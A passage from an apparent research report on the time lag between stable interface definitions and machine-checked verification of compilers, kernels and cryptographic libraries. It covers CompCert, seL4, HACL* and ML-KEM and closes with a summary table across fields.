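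The 2014 version of CakeML included verified parsing, type inference, memory management and generation of x86-64 machine code. It also avoided a weakness of CompCert, which relies on an unverified OCaml compiler to turn its own source code into a program. CakeML's developers wrote their compiler as a function in HOL4's logic, used a tool to produce an equivalent CakeML program with a proof, and then ran the compiler on that program inside the logic. This produced the compiler's own machine code and a theorem that the code implements the compiler correctly. Later versions produce code for five processor families.

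Both projects built a new compiler around a proof. Alive2, which Nuno Lopes, John Regehr and colleagues published in 2021, works with a compiler that people already use. It compares a piece of LLVM's intermediate code before and after an optimisation. If an SMT solver finds an input on which the new code does something the old code did not allow, the optimisation is wrong.

Running Alive2 on LLVM's own tests exposed 47 new bugs. The work also led to eight corrections to the manual that defines LLVM's intermediate language, so part of the problem was an unsettled specification. Alive2 requires no changes to LLVM, but it gives a weaker guarantee than CompCert. It examines only a limited number of passes through each loop, so it can miss bugs, and nobody has proved Alive2 itself correct.

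### Was C ever stable?

C was first standardized in 1989, but the standard leaves much undecided. Yang and colleagues count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 revision, such as signed integer overflow, for which the compiler may do anything. In another 52 cases, such as the order of evaluating a function's arguments, the compiler may choose among several options.

For example, several compilers treated x + 1 > x as always true for signed integers, yet computed the largest integer plus one as the smallest integer. These results contradict each other, but both are allowed because signed overflow is undefined.

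CompCert's developers did not have to wait for the standard to settle such questions. They gave signed overflow a definite result and fixed one order of evaluation, as the standard permits. They treated other undefined operations, such as reading through a null pointer, as errors. Undefined behaviour therefore seems to have weakened the guarantee more than it delayed the proof. CompCert's theorem does not cover runs in which a C program reads past the end of an array, so users have to rule out such errors separately.

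Memory is a harder case. If two arrays are adjacent in memory, a pointer just past the end of the first has the same address as the start of the second. The 1989 standard did not make clear whether a program may use that pointer to change the second array, and the standards body published a detailed model of where pointers come from only in 2025. CompCert treats each array as a separate block, so a pointer into one can never become a pointer into another. Its developers refined their memory model in 2010 and changed the treatment of pointers just past an array's end in 2013.

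Until 2011, the C standard also had no rules for threads, which let a program do several things at once. CompCert's main theorem covers only single-threaded programs. So 1989 is a fair starting date for ordinary single-threaded C, but not for all C.

### From research to aircraft

Makers of safety-critical software had reason to want CompCert. To avoid compiler bugs, some turned off all optimisations, which made programs slower, and reviewed the assembly code by hand, which took time. In 2012, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues evaluated CompCert at Airbus for flight control software in the most critical safety category (*Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*).

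Industrial use took longer. In 2014, the German company AbsInt agreed to sell and support CompCert. In *CompCert*, Kästner, Wünsche and colleagues (2018) describe how the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen used the compiler for software certified under IEC 60880, a standard for nuclear power plants. MTU already avoided many of C's difficulties. According to AbsInt's *User story*, MTU's programmers mostly use integer arithmetic, with few type conversions.

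Certification for aircraft came 14 years after the Airbus evaluation. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) announced that a project to build a computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft was the first in critical avionics able to claim certification credit for its choice of compiler. With that credit, a proof about the source code can now replace some tests of the compiled code.

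### The lags for C and Standard ML

| End point | C, from 1989 | Standard ML, from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| First proof | CompCert's first public release, 2008: 19 years | CakeML, 2014: 24 years |
| First production use | MTU's nuclear software, by 2018: at most 29 years | No known case by 2026: at least 36 years |
| Routine verification | Not reached for GCC or Clang by 2026: at least 37 years | Not reached for the main compilers by 2026: at least 36 years |

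Counting Leroy's 2006 proof of CompCert's back end would cut the first-proof lag for C to 17 years, but that proof began at Cminor, an intermediate language, rather than C. Counting from the first book on C, published in 1978, would lengthen the lag to 30 years. CompCert has reached routine verification, since its developers update the proof with each release, but most C programmers use other compilers. The figures for Standard ML are generous because CakeML implements a related language rather than the one defined in 1990.

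Standard ML took longer than C, even though it had a mathematical definition from the start. The comparison isn't quite fair, because CakeML's proof also covered parsing, memory management and the compiler's own machine code. Still, demand seems to have mattered more than a clean definition. Aircraft and power plants depended on C, and people were willing to pay for a verified C compiler.

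## How long did operating system kernels take?

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. It schedules programs and limits which memory each can use. Nothing protects the rest of the machine from its bugs, so kernels were an obvious target for verification. Researchers began trying in 1973, but nobody verified a realistic kernel until 2009.

### PSOS, UCLA Secure Unix and KIT

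The 1973 project was the Provably Secure Operating System, or PSOS, a design for both hardware and software. It had 17 layers, and the lowest six were meant to be hardware. The team specified its modules in a formal language, including some as high-level as secure e-mail. But Klein's *Operating System Verification* reports that the team did only a few simple proofs as illustrations, and none about code. It isn't clear how much of the system was built.

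UCLA Secure Unix, from the same decade, was meant to offer the standard Unix interface on top of a small verified kernel. The team planned to write four descriptions of this kernel, from a model of who may access what down to the Pascal code, and to prove each consistent with the one above it. By 1980, after four to five person-years, they had finished about 90% of the specifications and 20% of the code proofs. Writing the specifications had exposed significant security errors, but the team found the code proofs painful and advised others to wait for better tools. The system was also up to ten times slower than ordinary Unix, which they blamed on their compiler and the time spent switching between programs.

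In 1987, William Bevier finished a proof for a much smaller kernel called KIT ("kernel for isolated tasks"). He used the prover that Hunt had used for the FM8501, and showed that about 300 assembly instructions make one processor behave like several separate tasks that exchange messages. Klein considers KIT the first kernel that fully deserves to be called formally verified. But it fails the "realistic" test because it could not create new tasks or let tasks share memory. More than a decade passed before anyone made another serious attempt.

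### Microkernels and L4

A Unix-style kernel includes file systems, networking and device drivers, and today's mainstream kernels have tens of millions of lines of code. A microkernel, which leaves these services to ordinary programs, can have about 10,000 lines. Programs request services from each other by sending messages through the kernel.

The difficulty was speed. In the early 1990s, sending one message took about 100 microseconds, and developers were moving services back into the kernel to avoid the delay. In 1993 Jochen Liedtke demonstrated a kernel that could send one in only 5 microseconds on a 50 MHz processor. He allowed a feature into the kernel only if moving it outside would prevent the system from providing the required functions. *L4 Microkernels* (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016) reports that the resulting interface, L4, circulated among researchers from 1995.

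Later versions of L4 kept threads, separate address spaces, short messages, and drivers that run as ordinary programs, but dropped much of the rest. For example, L4 originally allowed long messages, which the kernel copied from one program's memory to another's. If part of that memory was missing, the kernel had to stop partway through and call an ordinary program to supply it. This created many tricky cases, and people rarely used long messages. Each message could also have four time limits, with values from a millisecond to weeks, but in practice people chose only zero or infinity.

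Later L4 kernels dropped both features, partly for reasons unrelated to proof. Unverified L4 kernels shipped in billions of mobile devices. So by the mid-2000s, anyone who wanted to verify a microkernel could draw on ten years of experience of which parts of the interface mattered.

### A prototype that doubled as a specification

In 2004 Gernot Heiser, Kevin Elphinstone and Gerwin Klein started a project in Australia to build seL4, a verified L4-style kernel that would be at most 10% slower than the fastest existing ones.

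Kernel designers usually want to try ideas on real programs, while proof engineers usually want simple mathematical definitions. To satisfy both, the team used Haskell, a programming language in which functions behave much like mathematical functions. The designers wrote prototypes of the kernel in Haskell and connected them to a hardware simulator so they could run real programs. The proof engineers imported the same prototypes into Isabelle.

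The Haskell version was too slow for real use and needed a support system much bigger than the kernel, so the team rewrote it by hand in C. They did not have to trust this translation, or the one into Isabelle, because the final proof is about the C code itself.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

*seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) describes the kernel at three levels:

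| Level | Choosing the next thread | Recording who was given access to memory |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | Pick any thread that can run, or the idle thread | A tree |
| Executable specification (from Haskell) | Search queues ordered by priority, and take turns within each | A linked list with level numbers |
| C code | The same search, with pointers, arrays and packed bits | The same list, laid out in memory |

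The proof shows that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

Each of the two steps is a simulation argument like CompCert's, but in the opposite direction. The team proved that whenever the two levels are in matching states and the lower level makes a transition, the higher level can make one that leaves them in matching states again.

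CompCert's direction of proof would not work here, because the abstract specification lets the kernel choose any thread to run. A real scheduler makes only one of those choices and could not match the others.

The model lets user programs make any change to memory they can access, so the theorem also covers malicious programs. The theorem implies that the kernel never crashes, never reads outside an array and always returns from a system call, provided the proof's assumptions hold.

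### The invariants

Most of the work was finding and proving invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that are true before and after every system call. The team proved about 80 of them. Invariants took 80% of the effort in the first refinement step, and the rest went to matching the two descriptions.

Memory reuse is one example of why the kernel needs invariants. seL4 controls access with capabilities, tokens that identify an object and give the holder certain rights over it. Before the kernel reuses a piece of memory, it must check that nothing still refers to the old contents. The invariants the team proved let it do this by comparing a few nearby pointers instead of searching the whole system, which would be slow. Two of these invariants are that every live object has a capability in the right place in the tree, and that the object and its capability together record enough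 to find everything that refers to the object.

Invariants about memory take a lot of work to prove because every kernel operation has to preserve them, even those that seem unrelated to memory. Klein notes that the UCLA team had also been surprised by how heavily a kernel's data structures depend on each other. This interdependence may be especially strong in microkernels, since designers move anything that can stand alone out of the kernel.

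### How the team made the kernel easier to verify

The designers avoided having two things happen at once by limiting the proof to one processor core and turning off interrupts (signals from devices that need attention) while the kernel is running. Some operations, such as deleting a large object, take too long to keep interrupts off throughout, so the kernel checks for a waiting interrupt at a few chosen points. If it finds one, it leaves the operation, handles the interrupt and starts the operation again.

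The seL4 team also moved decisions about memory out of the kernel. Once the kernel has started, it gives all free memory to the first user program. To create a thread, a program has to supply the memory in which the kernel will keep the thread's data. The team therefore had to prove that the mechanism works, but not that user programs divide the memory sensibly.

The programmers also gave up parts of C, including "go to" statements, calls through function pointers and pointers to local variables. They wrote a tool that generates the C code for packing several small values into one machine word, along with the code's specification and proof.

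The kernel was fast despite these restrictions. On one Arm processor, passing a message took 188 processor cycles, about 10% fewer than on any other kernel Heiser and Elphinstone had measured on the same hardware.

### What the proof cost and what it found

The team completed the proof on 29 July 2009. Isabelle users write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. The team had tracked its progress by counting the hundreds of "sorries" that remained, according to the seL4 Foundation's *History*.

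The seL4 kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof had 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. CompCert needed about five lines of proof for each line of compiler code, but the seL4 figure includes general libraries and generated proofs, so the two are not quite comparable.

Designing and programming the seL4 kernel took about 2.5 person-years, including its two specifications. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which 9 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse and 11 into the proof of seL4 itself. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar kernel would next time take 8 person-years, including the proof, which is twice the effort of building one conventionally without special assurance. The code and proofs have been public since 2014, so anyone can rerun the proof, but the effort figures come from the team's own records.

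Proving that the C code matched the executable specification exposed 160 bugs, of which testing and other methods had found only 16. Most were typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. The earlier proof, relating the two specifications, led to about 500 changes, roughly half of which fixed mistakes in the design or algorithms.

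Two other projects from the same years show that the choice of target mattered. VFiasco began in 2001 and tried to verify an existing L4 kernel written in C++. Its researchers never finished a mathematical definition of the parts of C++ they needed, whereas the seL4 team could build on a 1998 definition of C. The German project Verisoft tried to verify everything from the processor, which was not in wide use, to the applications. By 2008 the public part of the project had taken about 30 person-years, and roughly three quarters of its proofs had been machine-checked.

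### Secrecy, machine code and new processors

The 2009 theorem was about correctness. In 2011 the team proved integrity, meaning that a program can change only the data that the access policy allows it to change. A proof of confidentiality followed in 2012.

Confidentiality is harder because programs can communicate without sending messages. Klein gives the example of a secret program that uses all its processor time to signal a 1 and gives some up to signal a 0. A spy program can read the signal by checking whether it received extra time. The confidentiality proof therefore required developers to set a schedule for when each group of programs would run before the system started. Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 proofs, did not announce a verified way to load and switch between such schedules on a running system until June 2026.

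In 2013 the team removed the compiler from the trusted base. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code*, a post on Heiser's blog, explains that a tool converts the C code and the machine code into a common form. SMT solvers then prove the two equivalent, one short stretch of code at a time. This technique is called translation validation. CompCert uses it for register allocation, and the seL4 team applied it to GCC, an unverified compiler.

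Each new type of processor needed more proof, because about half of seL4's code depends on the processor. The original proof was for 32-bit Arm chips. Proofs of functional correctness followed for 64-bit x86 in 2018, RISC-V in 2020 and 64-bit Arm in 2024. RISC-V also had proofs for the machine code, integrity and confidentiality by December 2021, but the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm came in August 2026. Comparable proofs for 64-bit Arm, one of the world's most widely used kinds of processor, therefore came 15 to 17 years after the kernel was first verified in 2009.

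### What seL4's proofs still assume

The proofs still assume that the hardware works and that the remaining assembly code and the code that starts the kernel are correct. The original proof also assumed that the kernel uses the processor's cache operations correctly, and this assumption caused trouble in 2026. In July, the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a possible crash on 32-bit Arm chips, which could happen when a program asked for a cache operation at an address where memory was no longer available.

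The proofs also don't cover timing leaks. Researchers have been working on "time protection", which would stop one program from learning about another by measuring delays. Sison's *Verification and cross-domain communication update* says this work used to break many of seL4's existing proofs, until the team rethought its approach.

Finally, the proofs cover only one processor core. Proofcraft is extending them to a design that runs a separate copy of seL4 on each core, which avoids most of the difficulty of several cores changing the same data.

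### CertiKOS and Hyperkernel

In 2016, researchers at Yale published CertiKOS, a kernel that runs on several cores at once. They verified its roughly 6,500 lines of C and assembly code in Coq. The team divided the kernel into many thin layers, each with its own specification, so they could verify a function using the specifications of the layers below it and ignore the code there. They also proved that each function behaves as specified whatever order the other cores act in, as long as those cores follow rules such as taking a lock before changing shared data.

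Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020), who worked on seL4 and so are not neutral, say in *seL4 in Australia* that CertiKOS is simpler than seL4 and gave up speed to make verification easier. But they accept that CertiKOS showed that multicore verification is possible in principle.

A group at the University of Washington designed Hyperkernel, published in 2017, to avoid handwritten proofs. The group started with the system calls of xv6 and changed any that might need a loop of unknown length. For example, the Unix call "dup" makes a second reference to an open file and gives it the lowest unused number, so the kernel has to search for that number. In Hyperkernel, the calling program chooses the number, and the kernel only checks that it is free.

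After these changes, an SMT solver could check all 50 system calls in under an hour of computing time. People still had to write the specifications and redesign the interface. The redesigned calls differ from those of Unix, so Hyperkernel is another case in which a team changed the interface to suit the proof.

### From a helicopter to cars

The best-known test of seL4 was on a Boeing helicopter, the Unmanned Little Bird. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA, the US military's research agency, broke into it and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Boeing's engineers then rebuilt its mission computer's software on seL4. They first ran the existing Linux system inside a virtual machine, then split it into isolated parts, and finally rewrote the most important parts to run directly on seL4.

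*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) describes a February 2017 flight with a safety pilot on board. Hackers had full control of the camera's virtual machine but could not escape it or affect the flight. Most of the software on board was unverified, and the proof mattered because it ensured that those parts stayed separate.

By 2020 a secure communication device based on seL4 had approval for defence use with information classified up to "secret". The Chinese carmaker NIO has used the kernel in mass-produced electric cars since 2024.

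Those uses came long after the proof, partly because seL4 was proprietary until 2014 and partly because every user had to build or adapt the file systems, network software and device drivers that a microkernel leaves out. Heiser writes in *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026) that most successful projects either worked closely with seL4's creators or hired several graduates of the creators' university. Ready-made operating systems built on seL4 have recently made it easier to adopt.

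### Keeping seL4 verified

The effort needed to update the proof depends less on how much code changes than on how many invariants the change disturbs. In the original project, a new system call that combined several existing ones took a day to design and program and less than a person-week to verify. Adding interrupts and address spaces took 1.5 to 2 person-years of proof work. A faster way of replying to messages changed less than 5% of the code, but it broke important invariants about capabilities and took about one person-year to verify.

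The largest later change gives programs strict limits on processor time, so that safety-critical tasks can share a chip with less important ones. Heiser and colleagues expected to finish verifying it in early 2020. Proofcraft finished in June 2026, but only for RISC-V. In the meantime, users who needed the feature had to run an unverified version of the kernel. The proof work uncovered further problems in the code.

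seL4's proofs have grown to more than a million lines in total. Smaller features now sometimes come with their proofs, as the new schedules did in 2026. Verification is therefore close to routine for seL4's established versions, but not for its most ambitious new features.

### The lags for microkernels and for Unix

| End point | What happened | Date | Years after L4's interface (1995) |
|---|---|---|---|
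| First proof | Functional correctness of seL4 | 2009 | 14 |
| First production use | Defence communication device | by 2020 | at most 25 |
| Routine verification | Not reached for L4 kernels in general | after 2026 | at least 31 |

By the stricter count, which starts from seL4's own interface, the first proof came in under five years and deployment in about 15 at most. The 14-year figure better describes how long it took to verify a kernel of this kind.

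Verifying a kernel with the Unix interface took until the 2026 proof about xv6, 55 years after the first Unix manual. If xv6 is too small to count as realistic, no one has yet verified a realistic kernel with that interface.

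## How long did cryptographic libraries take?

A cryptographic library contains the functions that other software uses to encrypt data, sign it and agree on secret keys. These functions are far easier to specify than a kernel. SHA-256, for example, turns an input of almost any length into a 32-byte fingerprint, and its official definition takes 25 pages. *HACL* (Zinzindohoué, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a verified library that condenses this definition into 70 lines of a formal language and implements it in 313 lines of C. The definition also has to stay fixed, because two computers can communicate securely only if they compute exactly the same function.

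A single arithmetic error in a cryptographic library can let an attacker recover a private key. In 2016 and 2017, the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used library, issued 11 security notices for bugs in its core functions. Six were for memory errors, three for timing leaks, and two for incorrect arithmetic on large numbers.

### Correctness, timing and protocol security

A proof of correctness doesn't rule out leaks through timing. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret code one byte at a time and stops at the first mismatch. An attacker who can measure the delay can work out the code byte by byte.

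Programmers therefore write "constant-time" code, which never branches on a secret, never uses one to choose a memory address, and never passes one to an instruction whose speed depends on its inputs, such as division. HACL*'s developers enforced these rules by giving secret integers their own type, which doesn't allow division, ordinary comparisons or use as an array index. They rely on a theorem that two runs of such a program with different secrets take the same branches and access the same memory addresses. The theorem doesn't cover other leaks, such as power consumption, and an ordinary C compiler can reintroduce a branch that the programmer avoided.

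Constant-time code is also easy to get wrong. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (Ho, Fournet and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in code for FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on keys. To compare two arrays without branching, the code combines their differences into a 16-bit number d, which is 0 only if the arrays are equal. It then subtracts 1 from d in 32-bit arithmetic. If d was 0, the result wraps around to thirty-two 1s. Otherwise, the top 16 bits of the result are 0. Shifting the result right by 16 bits and keeping the lowest eight bits would therefore give 255 for equal arrays and 0 for different ones.

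The programmer had shifted by 8 bits, so some arrays that differed, such as those with d = 65,535, also gave 255. As a result, the program could return a value that depended on a secret after a check had failed. The correctness proof exposed the bug, but it did not cover timing.

A third kind of proof shows that a protocol, the sequence of messages that two computers exchange, is secure. This is needed because even a perfect implementation of a bad protocol is insecure. These proofs typically show that anyone who could break the protocol could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve, so the guarantee depends on that belief being correct.

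### Arithmetic modulo 2²⁵⁵ − 19

In 2006, Daniel Bernstein published Curve25519, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public connection. Its calculations use whole numbers modulo p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by p. A specification can define addition in one line as (a + b) mod p.

The code is longer because a processor works on 64 bits at a time. Fast implementations split each number into five "limbs" of about 51 bits:

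a = a₀ + 2⁵¹a₁ + 2¹⁰²a₂ + 2¹⁵³a₃ + 2²⁰⁴a₄

Limbs work like digits, except that each has 13 spare bits in its 64-bit word. To add two numbers, the code adds the matching limbs without carrying. A limb can temporarily grow past 51 bits, just as you could write 7 + 8 as a single "digit" 15 and carry the 1 later.

Multiplication produces 25 products of limbs. Some belong at position 2²⁵⁵ or higher, beyond the top limb. Because 2²⁵⁵ leaves a remainder of 19 when divided by p, the code multiplies these products by 19 and adds them back 255 bits lower. For example, a₄b₁ belongs at 2²⁵⁵ and becomes 19a₄b₁ in the lowest position. The code then carries, keeping 51 bits in each limb and passing the rest to the next one. It multiplies the carry out of the top limb by 19 and adds it to the lowest limb.

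Carrying is slow, so programmers postpone it. If they wait too long, a limb can reach 2⁶⁴ and the processor drops the top bit. An overflow in the lowest limb makes the answer too small by 2⁶⁴. This may happen for so few inputs that random tests never find it. Carry mistakes were the leading cause of wrong results in OpenSSL's cryptographic code.

Skipping the final reduction causes a similar problem. Five limbs can hold 2²⁵⁵ − 18, which equals 1 modulo p, so the code should output 1. Only 19 of the 2²⁵⁵ possible values need this final reduction. In 2014 Adam Langley reported a missing reduction in his own widely used Curve25519 code. He then tried to rule out such bugs with formal methods, but gave up when he couldn't prove even addition correct with the tools of the time.

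HACL*'s developers managed it three years later. They defined a function that converts limbs back into the number they represent, and proved that if every sum aᵢ + bᵢ is below 2⁶⁴, the limbs of the result represent (a + b) mod p. Programmers who call the addition routine must prove that the input limbs are small enough, and that proof fails if they forget a necessary carry.

The proof also showed which carries in Langley's code were unnecessary. Removing them saved about 3,400 processor cycles per key calculation and made the verified code about 2% faster than his.

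### Fiat-Cryptography and s2n-bignum

Fiat-Cryptography, from MIT, generates the arithmetic code instead. Its developers proved general algorithms correct once in Coq. A user supplies a prime and a word size, and the generator specialises the algorithms, calculates how large each limb can get, and produces code only if all the values fit in machine words. A new prime therefore needs no new proof. In 2018, Google added the generated code to BoringSSL, the cryptographic library Chrome uses. The generated code covers the arithmetic but not everything built on it.

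Amazon's s2n-bignum is handwritten assembly code for Arm and x86 processors. John Harrison, who had formalised the real numbers in the 1990s, and colleagues use HOL Light to verify the machine code itself. Amazon includes the routines in its library AWS-LC, which also contains other verified code. In tests by Ho and colleagues, AWS-LC computed SHA-2 hashes (the family that includes SHA-256) faster than the other verified libraries they measured.

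### Project Everest and HACL*

HACL* became part of Project Everest, which Microsoft Research started in 2016 with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University. The project aimed to replace the software behind secure web connections with verified versions. Its members wrote most of the code in F*, a language that uses an SMT solver for much of the proving, and translated it into C.

Mozilla's *Verified cryptography for Firefox 57* (September 2017) announced that HACL*'s Curve25519 code would ship in the browser that November. The new code performed 19,500 key calculations per second on 64-bit machines, compared with 15,100 for the code it replaced. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) reports that speed was essential because many potential users would not otherwise have discussed adopting the code. The code was also easier to adopt because users could copy a few readable C files into their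 own software. WireGuard, a private-network program in the Linux kernel, adopted the project's Curve25519 code, and Python adopted HACL*'s hash functions.

The fastest ciphers needed assembly code, so the team built a tool called Vale to verify it. Their first verified assembly version of AES-GCM, which protects most secure web traffic, was 6.5 times slower than OpenSSL's. They caught up by verifying OpenSSL's design, which encrypts 12 blocks ahead of the authentication step to keep the processor busy. One researcher spent two days convinced that the design failed in a rare case before finding the invariant that showed it was correct.

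HACL* has about 245,000 lines of source and proof for 135,000 lines of C and assembly, or fewer than two lines for each line of output. The ratio for seL4 is 23, although HACL*'s developers often generate several versions of a function from one proof. Ed25519, a signature scheme and the hardest part of the original library, took about three person-weeks because the developers could reuse much of the work on Curve25519 and hashing.

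Huang and colleagues put the effort for HACL* at less than one person-year, apparently excluding the work on F* itself, which took a significant share of the project's resources. Verifying an existing library can take longer. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026) report in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* that three people spent five months verifying curve25519-dalek, a Rust library used in Signal.

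The proofs were sometimes fragile. Even renaming a variable could make the solver fail, and the Everest team kept using a 2019 version of the solver until 2024.

### Why TLS was harder

TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, begins with a "handshake", in which two computers choose a version of the protocol and agree on keys. Its "record layer" then uses those keys to protect the data.

In 2013, researchers at Microsoft and Inria published miTLS, a verified implementation of TLS 1.2 and earlier versions. It worked with other TLS software, but its developers meant it as a reference implementation rather than a product. Project Everest set out to build a fast version that also supported TLS 1.3. The team verified the record layer in 2017, before the TLS 1.3 standard was final, but never finished the machine-checked proof of the handshake.

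That proof required knowledge of the standard, the low-level code, F* and the cryptographic argument, and nobody on the team was an expert in all four. The team had also tried to connect the C-like code directly to the security proof. In hindsight, they thought it might have been easier to prove a simpler model secure and then show that the code refines it.

By 2025, other researchers had proofs for Bert13, a TLS 1.3 implementation in Rust. They used F* to check that the program parses messages correctly and doesn't crash, Rocq to check how it derives keys, and ProVerif, an automatic protocol analyser, to check secrecy and authentication. ProVerif treats encryption as unbreakable, so its result is weaker than a proof about real ciphers.

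Microsoft used Everest's TLS code in early versions of its software for QUIC, a newer internet protocol, but the handshake was unverified. Amazon has verified parts of its own TLS library, s2n, which took more than three person-years for about 700 lines of code, according to Huang and colleagues.

The attempts to verify TLS 1.3 were useful even before they succeeded, because Everest's researchers and others found flaws in the drafts. One flaw let an attacker trick two computers into using an older version of TLS and then exploit that version's weaknesses. It was fixed before the standard was published.

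### ML-KEM

ML-KEM, standardised in August 2024, lets computers agree on keys in a way that should withstand attacks by quantum computers. Researchers in the Formosa project verified implementations of Kyber, the design ML-KEM is based on, in 2023. They presented proofs for ML-KEM itself in the same month as the standard was published.

The Rust library libcrux, from the company Cryspen, also had partly verified ML-KEM code, which Firefox was using by mid-2025. In 2026 Ho and colleagues verified the ML-KEM code in SymCrypt, the main cryptographic library for Windows.

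Unlike Curve25519, the ML-KEM standard includes a loop that is not obviously guaranteed to stop. The loop fills an array with random numbers below 3,329 by drawing 12-bit numbers and rejecting any that are too large. Ho and colleagues proved that it always stops. The random-number generator scrambles its internal state reversibly, so its output must eventually repeat, and one full cycle includes the initial state, which contains enough zeros to keep filling the array. The proven limit on how long the loop can run is extremely large, but in practice it ends quickly.

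### Flaws in and around verified libraries

In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), Karthikeyan Bhargavan, who worked on HACL* and is now at Cryspen, describes the errors found in the library over nine years of use. Its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications. Users more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to different platforms.

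The tools had bugs too. The Project Everest Team counts 26 that could have let F* accept a false proof, although most arose only in unusual programs. It also found six in the translator from F* to C. For example, (255 + 1)/2 is 0 in F*'s 8-bit arithmetic because the sum wraps around to 0, but the translated program gave 128 because C first converts the numbers to a larger type.

Libcrux has caused a sharper dispute. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists thirteen flaws in libcrux and a related library. Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, audits cryptographic code. Nine of the flaws were in unverified code, including one that caused decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum encryption. The other four were in specifications or proofs.

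Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) explains one of these. ML-KEM compresses numbers by dividing by 3,329 and rounding, which a program can do by adding half the divisor, 1,664, before dividing. Decompression divides by a power of two, but the specification still added 1,664. It therefore turned 0 into 832 when dividing by 2, although the Rust code was correct.

Trying to finish the proof would have exposed the mistake in the specification, because correct code cannot match an incorrect specification and the proof would have failed. Symbolic Software therefore isn't quite right to argue that a finished proof would only have shown the code to be correct against the wrong definition. The mistake went unnoticed because the build was set to accept that part of the proof without checking it, while the documentation listed the module as verified. Bhargavan had written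 that no bugs had been found in libcrux's verified code, which is defensible only if bugs in specifications and unchecked proofs don't count.

Ho and colleagues reduce this risk by running their specifications on official test cases and proving facts about them, for example that decryption reverses encryption. Testing the decompression formula on zero would have caught the libcrux mistake.

Security proofs can also leave out some of the ways people use a protocol. Everest's researchers proved on paper that TLS 1.3 derives its keys securely. But if more than two parties share the same pre-shared key, an attacker can still send a party's own messages back to it as if they came from someone else.

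### The lags, and why they shrank

| Stable abstraction | First proof | First production use |
|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, 2001 | OpenSSL's C code, 2015: 14 years | Python, by 2023: at most 22 years |
| Curve25519, 2006 | HACL*, 2017: 11 years | Firefox, 2017: 11 years |
| TLS 1.2, 2008 | miTLS, 2013: 5 years | No known complete implementation by 2026: at least 18 years |
| TLS 1.3, 2018 | Bert13, by 2025: at most 7 years | No known complete implementation by 2026: at least 8 years |
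| ML-KEM, 2024 | Formosa, 2024: under 1 year | Firefox, by 2025, with incomplete proofs: about 1 year |

Several of these proofs, including HACL*'s, rely on an SMT solver rather than a small proof checker. A stricter definition of "machine-checked" would exclude them.

Much of the decline in the lag comes from differences in when each design was defined. The first proofs for SHA-256, Curve25519 and TLS 1.2 all date from 2013 to 2017, although the definitions were up to seven years apart. All three proofs seem to have depended on the same tools, and on the demand that followed serious attacks on TLS software. ML-KEM was defined after the tools and the demand already existed. Its lag also looks short because researchers had been studying Kyber since 2017. Counting from then, the first proof took about six years.

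Reusable proofs also reduced the work. Andrew Appel's 2015 proof about SHA-256 took about 9,000 lines of Coq, whereas HACL*'s specification, code and proof together took 708 lines of F*. HACL*'s developers also shared more than half of their modular arithmetic code between three algorithms. For SymCrypt, one part of ML-KEM initially took about six months to verify. A new algorithm now takes about a week, plus a few days of human review, but AI agents do most of that work.

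The same people also kept working on these problems. Bhargavan went from HACL* to libcrux, and at least four contributors to Everest later worked on SymCrypt. Some newer algorithms were also easier to verify. Bernstein (2017) credited the simplicity of Curve25519 for much of what made verified code in Firefox possible.

TLS 1.3 had most of these advantages, including years of analysis before publication, and its handshake still took up to seven years. The short lags are for individual functions rather than whole protocols. Verification is becoming routine for new functions in a few libraries, but most of SymCrypt's algorithms are still in unverified C and assembly.

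## What made verification feasible in these four fields, and what kept it out of others?

Each row of this table starts in the year someone published a usable definition of the interface. The lags are in years from that date, and "at least" means that the event had not happened by the end of 2026.

| Interface | First proof | First production use | Routine verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unix system calls, 1971 | xv6, 2026: 55, if xv6 counts as realistic | At least 55 | At least 55 |
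| Floating-point arithmetic, 1985 | AMD K5 division, 1995: 10 | 1996: 11 | At Intel, about 2000: about 15 |
| C, 1989 | CompCert, 2008: 19 | By 2018: at most 29 | At least 37 for the main compilers |
| Standard ML, 1990 | CakeML, 2014: 24 | At least 36 | At least 36 |
| L4 microkernels, 1995 | seL4, 2009: 14 | By 2020: at most 25 | At least 31 |
| SHA-256, 2001 | OpenSSL's C code, 2015: 14 | By 2023: at most 22 | Only in a few libraries |
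| Curve25519, 2006 | HACL*, 2017: 11 | 2017: 11 | Only in a few libraries |
| TLS 1.2, 2008 | miTLS, 2013: 5 | At least 18 | At least 18 |
| TLS 1.3, 2018 | Bert13, by 2025: at most 7 | At least 8 | At least 8 |
| ML-KEM, 2024 | Formosa, 2024: under 1 | By 2025: about 1 | Only in a few libraries |

The first-proof lags range from under a year to 55 years, so an average would mean little. But six of the ten first proofs came between 2008 and 2017, though the interfaces they covered were published anywhere from 1989 to 2008. As with the cryptographic libraries, this suggests that proofs in these fields became feasible only once the same tools were available.

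The wait between proof and production use seems to depend on how much users have to change. Mozilla could swap one Curve25519 function for another in the year of the proof. CompCert and seL4, which require users to switch to a new compiler or operating system, took up to about a decade.

### Eight candidate preconditions

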